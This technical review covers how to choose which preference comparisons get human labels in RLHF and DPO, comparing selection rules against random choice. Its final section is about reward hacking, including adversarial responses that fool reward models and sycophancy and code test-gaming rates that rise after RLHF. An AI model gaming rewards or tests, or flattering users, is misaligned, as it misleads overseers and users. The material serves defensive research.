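Asghari and colleagues asked for a label on every prompt and left the choice of prompts to future work. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses disagreement among reward models to decide which prompts need a human label. The current policy generates twenty responses to each prompt, and each reward model in the ensemble votes for the response it scores highest. The method sends a pair to the labeler if the votes are split and uses the ensemble's label if they mostly agree. A statistical rule sets the threshold between these two cases for each batch by splitting the prompts into the two most clearly separated groups.

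The ensemble's own labels train only the policy. Training the reward models on them would make the ensemble more confident in its existing predictions. The method also discards pairs for which the individual models predict close to even odds. In the table of five predictions, it would discard the top pair and keep the bottom one.

With equal numbers of labels, this method clearly beat ordinary online DPO and beat Liu and colleagues' method by a smaller but consistent margin. The tests used two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, with a reward model as the labeler. Some of the gain may come from more training data, because the policy also trained on pairs that required no labels. Policy drift is a particular risk for this design. If the policy develops a new habit that all the reward models wrongly score highly, they will agree, and the method will reinforce the habit without requesting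 a label for it.

### Keeping the ensemble current

Disagreement is useful only if the reward models have learned from recent comparisons. Otherwise they may still disagree about questions that people have since answered. Keeping them current by retraining from scratch in each of four rounds would mean processing 50,000 comparisons in total for one reward model. Five models would require 250,000, and a hundred would require 5 million.

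Small heads avoid most of this computation because the backbone has to process each response only once. Melikidze and colleagues and Melo and colleagues both freeze the backbone for this reason. Melo and colleagues reset and retrain their ensemble after each of 75 batches, so each head trains on a total of about 900,000 comparisons if every retraining makes one pass through the data. A full run still took only about a day on one GPU, plus the time to compute the backbone's representations, which was a few hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and about four days for models ten to twenty times larger.

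The team can do that calculation just once if the pool of responses is fixed, but an on-policy pool has new responses to process in every round. Sixteen responses to each of 5,000 prompts makes 80,000 per round, or 320,000 over the whole project. This amount of computation is manageable, but a frozen backbone may represent responses from the changed policy poorly. The 2026 DeepMind method therefore keeps training the backbone together with the main reward model, then adjusts the heads to match after every batch.

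Training on less data also saves computation. Dwaracherla and colleagues kept only the latest 3,200 comparisons. At the end of the example project, this would mean ignoring 84% of the labels the team had bought. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) replaces the ensemble with a probability distribution over a small subspace of the reward model's parameters. It updates this distribution with only the newest comparison, whereas an ordinary ensemble retrains every member on all the data so far.

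Reducing the compute needed to update an ensemble helps only when there are new labels to learn from. In a four-round schedule, even if the ensemble updates instantly, all 5,000 pairs in a round have to be chosen before any of that round's labels arrive. Diversity among the chosen pairs therefore matters more than it does when a simulated labeler immediately answers each batch of 64 questions.

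## Whether selection beats random choice

Two 2026 studies that compare active selection with random choice over thousands of labels seem to contradict each other. In one, an active rule usually did worse than random choice. In the other, two new rules matched random choice with a small fraction of the labels. The studies differ in where the responses came from and in how the rules measure the gap between two responses.

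### Active selection in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active preference learning (APL), the two-step rule from Muldrew and colleagues that favors pairs with a large reward gap, as computed from the policy itself. The current policy generated all the candidate responses and was trained directly on the labels with DPO.

The experiments used four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and 10,000 examples for each of three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The labeler was one of three reward models or one of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. After training, the same labeler judged how often the policy's responses beat those of the starting model. Oh and colleagues also tracked average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, to detect policies that scored well with the labeler but lost general ability. Each result is an average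 of three runs.

Random choice had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. The table shows six of the 27 combinations, including the most extreme result in each direction.

| Task, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, APL | Change in accuracy, random | Change in accuracy, APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
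| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |

With a GPT-5 model as judge, random choice won all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 points. On general instructions, the 7-billion-parameter policies trained with APL won 49% to 52% of the time against the model they started from, so training on those labels barely improved them. The policies trained with random choice won 53% to 58% of the time.

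The first two rows are the clearest case for APL. Gemma-2B lost 9.6 and 12.4 points of benchmark accuracy with random choice and almost none with APL. But the runs varied widely. The standard deviation behind the 9.6-point loss was 15.9 points, about what three runs would give if one lost 28 points and the other two lost almost nothing. In one run that collapsed, Gemma-2B's responses shrank from about 200 characters to none, while its win rate with the judge rose above 70%.

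Other results from Oh and colleagues cast doubt on their suggestion that APL may prevent collapses in fragile models. Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six combinations with random choice and in three with APL, a difference that chance could easily produce. On general instructions with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points with both methods.

Each cycle of selecting, labeling and training took 181 seconds with APL, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random choice. The extra time matters less when people do the labeling. With 64 pairs per cycle, APL would add about 15 hours on one GPU over the budget of 20,000 comparisons, which would cost little compared with at least $20,000 for the labels. That would be worth paying if the selected labels improved the policy more than random ones.

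### Two rules that look for large gaps

Melikidze and colleagues tested selection on a very different pool. For *ActiveUltraFeedback*, 30 open-weight models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters each answered about 60,000 prompts. A selection rule picked two of the 30 answers to each prompt, and a large language model scored both from 1 to 5 to decide the winner. The pool did not change during training, because none of the 30 models was the policy being trained. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the finished dataset, once as a policy with DPO and once as a reward model.

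The rules used an ensemble of 20 small heads to predict each answer's reward and its plausible range. The heads sat on a frozen backbone that was already a strong public reward model, so the rules benefited from preference labels that other people had collected. A team working in a new domain might not have such a model.

A small example shows how the rules differ. Suppose the ensemble makes these predictions for four answers:

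| Answer | Predicted reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 0 to 3 |
| C | −1 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
| D | −0.5 | −2.5 to 1.5 |

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB pair A with B because only these two could be the best. InfoMax pairs C with D because that pair has the widest range of plausible win probabilities.

Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules that pair a strong answer with a weak one. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random value from each answer's range and takes the highest, then draws again and takes the lowest. Here it pairs A or B with C or D. DeltaUCB has no randomness. It picks the pair with the largest gap that is still plausible:

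$$\max_{j \neq k} \; \sigma\big(\bar r_j - \underline r_k\big)$$

where $\bar r_j$ is the top of answer $j$'s range and $\underline r_k$ is the bottom of answer $k$'s. In the example it pairs B with D, whose gap could be as large as 5.5. Both rules still explore, since a wide range makes an answer more likely to look like the best or the worst.

The next table gives the judge's average scores for the winning and losing answers, and the gains over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO column averages four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. The last column is accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

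| Rule | Winner's score | Loser's score | Gain after DPO | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB produced better policies than 60,000 pairs from random choice or any of the bandit rules. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the results from the full dataset without active selection.

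### What the gains depend on

The advantage after DPO persists when the experiment is repeated. Over five seeds, DRTS averaged 11.4 points and DeltaUCB 10.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. Both also beat random choice by 5 to 7 points on three other sets of prompts. The chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, accounts for more than half of DRTS's advantage in the table, but DRTS still leads by an average of 4.7 points on the other three benchmarks.

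The advantage for reward models is less certain. Over the same five seeds, DRTS averaged 27.7 and DeltaUCB 28.2, close to the 27.8 for random choice. Melikidze and colleagues chose the settings behind the table's higher figures from as many as 12 combinations, by RewardBench 2 score, while random choice has no such settings to tune. Still, DeltaUCB scored 2 to 6 points higher than random choice on all four sets of prompts, so a small real gain is plausible.

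The training algorithm matters a lot. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO that also train the policy directly on comparisons:

| Algorithm | Random | DRTS | DeltaUCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.6 | 12.7 | 12.0 |
| IPO | 12.3 | 15.8 | 12.6 |
| SimPO | 16.6 | 18.1 | 17.5 |

SimPO trained on random pairs beat DPO trained on selected pairs, so a team that has tried only DPO might gain more from changing the algorithm than the selection rule. However, random choice needed a large dataset to do this, while the new selection rules reached their best results with far fewer pairs.

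The pool of answers matters even more, and large-gap selection evidently needs some bad ones to choose from. When DRTS could choose only among the 15 largest models' answers, its gain after DPO fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. The gain was 7.3 points with the 15 smallest models and 9.0 with the five largest and five smallest.

It is unclear whether these labels are worth buying, because a baseline that uses none gained 13.7 points after DPO, more than any other method. It pairs an answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. Reward models trained on these pairs did poorly, at 10.0 points, and the baseline did worse than random choice with IPO and SimPO. A team using DPO on everyday tasks may therefore get most of the benefit of large gaps without labels, and can keep its 20,000 human comparisons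 for questions whose answers it doesn't already know.

### Why large gaps help DPO

The unlabeled baseline comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes that a policy learns from the difference between two responses rather than from their absolute quality. Training can improve the policy even when both responses are worse than what it already writes, as long as one is better than the other in some informative way. In a controlled test, the preferred response had more sections than the rejected one. Training on such pairs made the model write more sections, even when both responses had too few.

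Near-tie theory leads to nearly the opposite recommendation, but for a different question. Suppose the policy currently rates two responses as equal, and people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. DPO's average push toward the better response is proportional to $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $p$ is the chance that people prefer it. The information in the label is proportional to $p(1-p)$.

| True reward gap | $p$ | Average push | Information |
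|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

With the same feature differences, the wide pair pushes the policy in the right direction about six times as hard, while the close pair carries about five times as much information. A reward model needs that information because it has to rank every response, whereas a policy trained for a few passes over its data benefits more from the stronger push. This explains why Zhao and Jun could improve a reward model by favoring unsettled pairs while DRTS improved policies by avoiding them.

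Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB produced poor reward models, and it isn't clear why. Both methods chose close pairs, but they also left out nearly all weak answers, so a reward model trained on those pairs had little chance to learn what a bad answer looks like. Melikidze and colleagues didn't separate the two effects.

### A large gap according to whom?

APL also selects pairs with large reward gaps, yet it did badly. It computes the gap from the policy's own implicit reward, $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, while DRTS and DeltaUCB use a separate reward model. If the policy already gives the better response a much higher implicit reward, training on that pair with DPO will change the policy little.

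Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two gaps into one score:

$$M = \big|r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big| - \big|\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big|$$

A pair scores highly if the reward model gives its two responses very different rewards and the policy hasn't learned that difference yet. If the reward model's gap is 3 points and the policy's implicit gap is 0.2, the score is 2.8. Once the policy's gap grows to 2.9, the score falls to 0.1. APL does the opposite and favors pairs with a large policy gap. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) agrees with this score in arguing for pairs with a small implicit gap.

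Huang and colleagues trained two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, on the top-scoring 40% of an existing dataset. Both did better than when trained on a random 40%, or on 40% chosen by either gap alone. A reward model had already labeled every pair, so the experiment shows which labeled pairs to train on but doesn't directly show which pairs to request labels for. A team could still use its current reward model to compute the score before requesting labels.

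The absolute values in the formula protect against bad labels. In one pair, the reward model preferred the wrong answer by 6.2 points while the policy preferred the right one by 5.5. A score that rewarded disagreement would give this pair 11.7, about seven times the dataset's average, but $M$ gives it only 0.7. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's labels much more often on pairs chosen by $M$ than on pairs chosen for disagreement. Bad labels are a risk for APL too, since its second step is meant to find confident mistakes by the policy, and some of the apparent mistakes will be the labeler's.

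Policy drift changes the second term. At the start of DPO, the policy equals the reference policy, so the second term is zero for every pair, and a large-gap rule and Huang's score select the same pairs. This is always the case in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, which chooses all the pairs before training the policy. In a project with several rounds, the second term grows, and a rule based only on the reward model's gap would keep requesting comparisons that the policy has already learned from.

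### How DeepMind's result fits

The tenfold reduction in labels in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* can be reconciled with *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where InfoMax did worse than random choice after DPO. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, whereas Asghari and colleagues use the labels to train a reward model, which then trains the policy. Their method gets some of the benefit of both kinds of pair, because the labels go to uncertain pairs while the policy learns mainly from pairs with large gaps.

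They also tried updating the policy without a reward model. The best version improved somewhat on offline RLHF but fell well short of online training with a reward model. InfoMax showed a similar pattern in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where its pairs were poor for DPO but produced a slightly better reward model than random pairs did.

### Gains over random choice by setting

Selection also beats random choice in some problems far from language models. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which a reward model needed 958 randomly chosen queries to reach a 10% error rate in predicting preferences. Choosing queries by mutual information reduced that to 563, and a rule that also targets the boundary between preferred and rejected outcomes reduced it to 413. The savings were larger when answers were noisier. However, a linear reward model never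 reached 10% even with the best rule, because it couldn't represent the true preferences.

The table collects the main comparisons. Gains in points are differences from random choice.

| Rule and study | Source of uncertainty or gap | What the labels train | Who writes the responses | Labeler | Result against random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APL, Muldrew and colleagues | Policy's probabilities | Policy | Current policy | GPT-4 | Win rate 0 to 5 points higher, with at most 768 labels |
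| APL, Oh and colleagues | Policy's probabilities | Policy | Current policy | Reward models, GPT-5 | Lower win rate in 17 of 27 comparisons |
| ActiveDPO, Lin and colleagues | Policy's gradients | Policy | Current policy | Reward model | Generally higher reward |
| DRTS, Melikidze and colleagues | 20 heads | Policy or reward model | 30 fixed models | Language model | +8.1 after DPO, +3.4 for reward models |
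| DeltaUCB, same study | 20 heads | Policy or reward model | 30 fixed models | Language model | +7.4 after DPO, +6.1 for reward models |
| InfoMax, same study | 20 heads | Policy or reward model | 30 fixed models | Language model | −3.0 after DPO, +1.9 for reward models |
| Double Thompson sampling, same study | 20 heads | Policy or reward model | 30 fixed models | Language model | −2.3 after DPO, −5.4 for reward models |
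| Double Thompson sampling, Dwaracherla and colleagues | 10 heads | Reward model | One fixed policy | Reward model | Same quality with about a tenth of the labels |
| Largest variance, Asghari and colleagues | 100 heads | Reward model, which trains the policy | Current policy | Reward model | Better, but no separate figure for selection |
| BAL-PM, Melo and colleagues | Ensemble and prompt diversity | Reward model | Fixed dataset | People | Same accuracy with 33% to 68% fewer labels |
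| Ensemble variance, Gleave and Irving | Separately fine-tuned models | Reward model | Fixed dataset | People | No significant gain |
| Greedy rule, Zhao and Jun | Confidence intervals | Reward model | Fixed dataset | People | More accurate over 50 runs |

Double Thompson sampling produced opposite results in two evaluations. Dwaracherla and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of 100 responses from one policy, so learning about the strongest responses helped. RewardBench 2 tests reward models on a much wider range of answers. The ranking of a selection rule can therefore reverse when the reward model is used differently.

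The three studies with human labels trained reward models but no policies. The studies that trained policies used programs as labelers. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* agreed with human annotators on only 62.7% of the comparisons in one benchmark.

The strength of the random baseline also varies. The responses in a random pair from the 30 models differed by almost a full point on the judge's five-point scale, so random choice already produced many clear contrasts. Its gain after DPO was still small, which left plenty of room for a better rule. In Oh and colleagues' experiments with strong judges, random on-policy pairs trained the policy well, so APL had a strong baseline to beat.

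### Tested and untested explanations

Oh and colleagues suggest two untested reasons why random choice did so well. Modern models may already have most of what alignment requires, and any pair of on-policy responses may be informative. Testing the first explanation would require repeating the comparison on models with weaker pretraining, and testing the second would require comparing on-policy and off-policy pools. The experiments do rule out poor labels as the only problem, since better judges didn't help APL. They covered only this one active rule, on models of at most 7 billion parameters.

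Melikidze and colleagues tested whether the mix of models in the pool matters, and it clearly does. Their claim that larger quality gaps cause the improvement has weaker support, because the rules also differ in which models' answers they select. Gap size alone also doesn't predict how the rules rank. A rule that had the judge score all 30 answers and paired the best with the worst produced the largest gaps, at 3.3 points, but a slightly smaller gain after DPO than DRTS did.

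Neither study tested DRTS or DeltaUCB on responses from the policy being trained, the case that matters most for a team collecting comparisons over several rounds. The closest evidence comes from the pool of 15 large models, where answers were probably similar in quality and DRTS gained very little. Responses from a single policy may be even more similar.

A team can estimate how much selection could improve on random choice by scoring sixteen responses to each of a few hundred prompts with its current reward model. If the scores for a prompt are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of sixteen are about 3.5 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for a random pair. If the standard deviation is 1 point, choosing the extremes raises the higher-scoring response's chance of being preferred from about 76% to 97%. If it is 0.2 points, the chance rises only from 56% to 67%, and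 errors in the reward model's scores would reduce that gain.

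## Whether the choice of comparisons can prevent reward hacking

Saving labels is of little use if the finished reward model still has flaws that the policy can exploit. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues froze a fully trained Atari reward model from their best run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's scores for the agent kept rising while the actual game score collapsed, and no new labels were coming in to correct the error. A better choice of comparisons can prevent this only if it gets people to judge the responses that the reward model scores too highly.

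### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Their simulated labeler was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained GPT-3 policies against those. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the labeler's average score followed the curve

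$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ sets the early gains and $b$ sets how soon errors overtake them. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, for example, the score peaks at about 1.8 when the divergence is 20 nats, and falls back to zero at 148 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the labeler's score. Training without a reward model therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

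More comparisons led to better scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any given distance from the initial policy, the penalty did not improve the labeler's score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

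The returns from extra labels shrink quickly, though. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. They prove that $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats can raise the average true reward by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

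where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p = 1$ and a generous KL budget, the limit is 4.6$\sigma$ for 20,000 comparisons and 4.8$\sigma$ for 40,000, so doubling the labeling budget raises it by about 3%. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied between 600 and 300,000 labels, and the trained reward models picked the best of up to 8,192 responses. The highest score they could reach grew about as slowly as the theory predicts.

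The bound assumes that nobody uses earlier labels to choose later pairs, so it leaves open how much active selection could add. A simple case gives some idea. One design in the paper compares every pair in a set of 200 responses, which takes 19,900 labels, and the best of 200 is on average about 2.7$\sigma$ above the mean. If labelers never made mistakes, comparing each winner with a new response could find the best of 20,001 responses with 20,000 labels, and that response is on average about 4.0$\sigma$ above the mean. Noisy labels would reduce this advantage. The calculation also leaves out exploits, because it assumes that the reward model uses its labels as well as possible.

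### Which exploits each rule would miss

Suppose the reward model scores a health answer 1 point too high when the answer includes a made-up claim that a doctor checked it. The reference policy adds this claim to 0.5% of its answers. A random sample of 500 pairs contains 1,000 answers, so the chance that at least one includes the claim is $1 - 0.995^{1000}$, or about 99%. But a pair can correct the reward model only if exactly one of its answers has the claim, and the team can expect only about five such pairs.

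Rarer exploits are harder to find and can still come to dominate the policy's answers. If the reward model scores an answer $\Delta$ points above the alternatives, the KL-regularized objective lets the policy multiply that answer's odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, or about 22,000 for $\Delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The table compares random pairs with a targeted search, assuming that the answers are otherwise equally good. In the search, the policy writes 64 answers to each of 500 prompts, and the team pairs the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with another chosen at random.

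| Answers with the line before training | Chance of finding it in 500 random pairs | Chance of finding it with the search | Answers with the line after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 39% | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 0.005% | 5% | 80% | 52% |

A random sample would probably miss an exploit that occurs in 1 of 20,000 answers, yet the exploit would appear in half of all answers after training. The search is much more likely to find it because the reward model's mistake pushes the exploit to the top of the ranking. The search requires 32,000 generated answers but no extra labels. Real answers differ in quality, so an extra point won't always put the exploit first, and the real chances of finding it are lower.

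Even when the exploit is among the candidate responses, uncertainty-based rules can miss it if the reward model scores it confidently, and disagreement-based rules can miss it if all the reward models make the same mistake. Rules that pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one, such as DRTS, are more likely to catch it. Double Thompson sampling tends to pair two high-scoring responses, and if both contain the exploit, the label can't show whether people object to it.

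On-policy sampling is unlikely to find a very rare exploit until the policy has started using it. Once half of the answers have the line, half of all random pairs will contain one answer with it and one without, so the next round should correct the mistake if people dislike the line. But the team will already have spent a round training a policy it can't use. If 99% of the answers have the line, only about 2% of random on-policy pairs will contain both kinds of answer. Reweighting the old comparisons won't help if none of them includes the line.

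Gao and colleagues estimate that covering the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds instead of one, with an equally good new reward model for each, raises the final score by $b\,d \ln k$. In the example with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, four rounds would raise the score at 20 nats from 1.8 to 4.3. This estimate is optimistic, since Wolf and colleagues' gains leveled off after the third round. The formula also implies that new rounds correct errors on unfamiliar responses but don't reduce the loss caused by ordinary noise in the reward model's scores.

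### Comparing the current policy with a reference policy

When nearly all of the current policy's responses contain an exploit, pairing them with the reference policy's responses restores the contrast. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use this idea in a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It starts with a reward function that a person wrote and that an agent can exploit. Each round then has three steps:

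1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
2. Record $k$ runs of this policy and $k$ runs of a reference policy, and collect labels for all $k^2$ pairs of one run from each.
3. Learn a correction to the reward. The loss favors lowering the reward of the losing run over raising that of the winner, and discourages changes where the original reward already ranked the pair correctly.

In an idealized case where the reward function overrates one of 1,000 possible actions, this pairing exposes the mistake with one comparison. Random pairs would take 500 on average.

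The experiments used four simulated tasks with known exploits. In one, the reward for controlling a fleet of self-driving cars is the average speed of traffic, so the cars learn to block the on-ramp and keep other vehicles off the highway. The simulated labeler used the true reward to judge from 361 to 6,241 pairs per round. Two of the baselines chose pairs by ensemble disagreement. One learned a reward from scratch, and the other learned a correction to the written reward.

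After two rounds, PBRR's policies earned substantially more true reward than every baseline on three tasks, and on the traffic task they tied with the baseline that learned from scratch. The baselines were also less stable, and their true reward sometimes fell as labels accumulated. The experiment is unusually direct evidence about selection because it measures true reward while the policy changes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also gave PBRR's loss to the disagreement-based baseline that learns a correction, and that baseline still used labels less efficiently than PBRR on every task but traffic. But PBRR did much worse with the ordinary preference loss, so choosing the right pairs wasn't enough by itself.

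A small gridworld shows how disagreement-based selection can fail. The agent should water tomatoes, but the written reward function also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered. The baseline drew its pairs only from the current policy, so people would have been comparing different routes to the sprinkler. The preferred routes were those that passed more tomatoes, so the reward for those few tomatoes went up, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid.

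These tasks differ greatly from language model training, and each was run with only three seeds. The label counts also overstate the information collected, since the 6,241 pairs came from just 158 runs. On a task of giving insulin to a simulated patient, longer training against the repaired reward eventually lowered the true reward again. In a language project, comparing the current policy with the reference policy may waste labels while training is going well, because the reference policy's responses soon become too easy to beat. These comparisons are most useful when the reward model strongly favors the current policy and the team doubts that people would agree.

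### Searching for responses that the reward model overrates

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) try to find the reward model's mistakes before the agent acts on them. Their method, ReQueST, uses a learned model of the environment to generate four kinds of hypothetical behavior: those with the most ensemble disagreement, the highest predicted reward, the lowest predicted reward, and the least similarity to earlier examples. The examples with the highest predicted reward are meant to expose reward hacking by letting a person see, and if necessary reject, the behavior that the reward model scores highest.

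In a navigation test, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started near the goal during training and near the trap during testing. Reward models trained only on places the agent had visited never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's agent never entered the trap. However, the test was designed so that ordinary exploration would miss the trap, and simulated users labeled single steps rather than pairs. Unrealistic examples can also be hard for people to judge. In a car-racing game, ReQueST worked best when it generated only realistic driving.

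For text, the search can use reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. This attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, which gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. In a simulated test on new prompts, every attack produced a response that the target reward model rated above average and the labeler rated near the bottom. When the responses came from an ordinary policy trained for three times too long, only about 1% of attempts succeeded. A deliberate search can therefore find flaws that a team would rarely see by waiting for its policy to overoptimize.

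Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response that was marked as better, and retrained the reward model. They didn't pay anyone to label these pairs. After two rounds, the attack stopped working, and RLHF could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

They also measured how well disagreement between two reward models predicts poor quality. The correlation between disagreement and the labeler's score was only −0.05 among ordinary responses, but −0.70 among responses from the adversarial policy. Disagreement is therefore much better at identifying exploits after a search has produced extreme cases. The search still depends on the second reward model scoring the exploit low, so it can't find a mistake that both models make equally.

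### Penalizing uncertain rewards without new labels

A team can also use disagreement to lower the reward instead of choosing what to label. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then combined their scores in three ways. Suppose four of them give a response 3 points and the fifth gives it −1, while all five give a second response 2 points:

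| How the scores combine | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.2 | 2 |
| Lowest score | −1 | 2 |
| Average minus half the variance | 0.92 | 2 |

The average favors the first response, and the two conservative methods favor the second.

Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the labeler, and they made 25% of the labels wrong in some experiments. When the reward models picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, both conservative methods avoided overoptimization completely, but averaging the reward models' scores still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the conservative methods also needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final score. Bukharin and colleagues reviewed this and other work on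 ensembles and concluded that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) also discounts rewards on which annotators disagree. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on gridworlds and simulated robots with three synthetic annotators. If three people judged each pair, 20,000 labels would cover only about 6,700 pairs. The method also assumes that the reward's errors are larger where uncertainty is higher, which is false for a mistake that all the models and annotators share.

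Penalties and labels work well together, since people can't judge every response the policy writes between rounds. But a penalty also steers the policy away from responses the ensemble is unsure about, including good ones, so fewer of them appear in the next on-policy pool and the team may not learn how people would judge them. The team can get around this by generating some candidates for labeling with a policy trained without the penalty.

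*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these defenses. In the paper's own method, one policy searches for exploits while a classifier learns to recognize them from the reward model's internal activations. The classifier then reduces the reward for suspected exploits during RLHF. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means cheating on tests instead of solving the problem.

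| Method | Sycophancy | Code gaming | Helpfulness in the sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 3.8% | 44.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 40.6% | 66.9 |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 36.4% | 72.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the exploits found | 43.1% | 32.3% | 70.4 |
| Classifier that reduces the reward | 36.4% | 18.4% | 78.6 |

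Retraining on exploits the search had found reduced both problems more than averaging reward models did, which supports choosing training pairs deliberately. The classifier worked even better. Beigi and colleagues think Bukharin and colleagues' method missed many exploits because its two reward models had learned the same biases from their training data. The table doesn't include the conservative ensemble methods, which might have done better than averaging.

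### If people prefer the exploit

All of these methods work only if a person or program recognizes that the exploit is bad. People can easily see random text in the middle of an answer, but they may not object to a false line saying that a doctor has checked the answer.

Suppose people choose the answer with that line 60% of the time because it sounds reassuring. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the line is then worth $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points. Five comparisons that isolate the line would estimate this value with a standard error of about 0.9, and 500 would reduce it to about 0.09. The extra labels reduce the reward model's uncertainty about the line's positive value. Ensemble members' scores for the line converge, so penalties for disagreement shrink and selection rules choose other pairs. With $\beta = 0.1$, an advantage of 0.41 points is enough to raise the share of answers with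 the line from 0.5% to about 22%.

The simulated experiments with PBRR, ReQueST and conservative ensembles can't capture this problem. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study.

The sycophancy results come closer to the real problem, because the reward model learned from Anthropic's human comparisons. Ordinary RLHF nearly doubled the rate of sycophancy. People may have preferred answers that agreed with them, or the reward model may have generalized badly from labels that were mostly sound. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. More comparisons of sycophantic and honest answers would correct a reward model that had generalized badly, but if the labelers preferred agreement, the new labels would reinforce the sycophancy.

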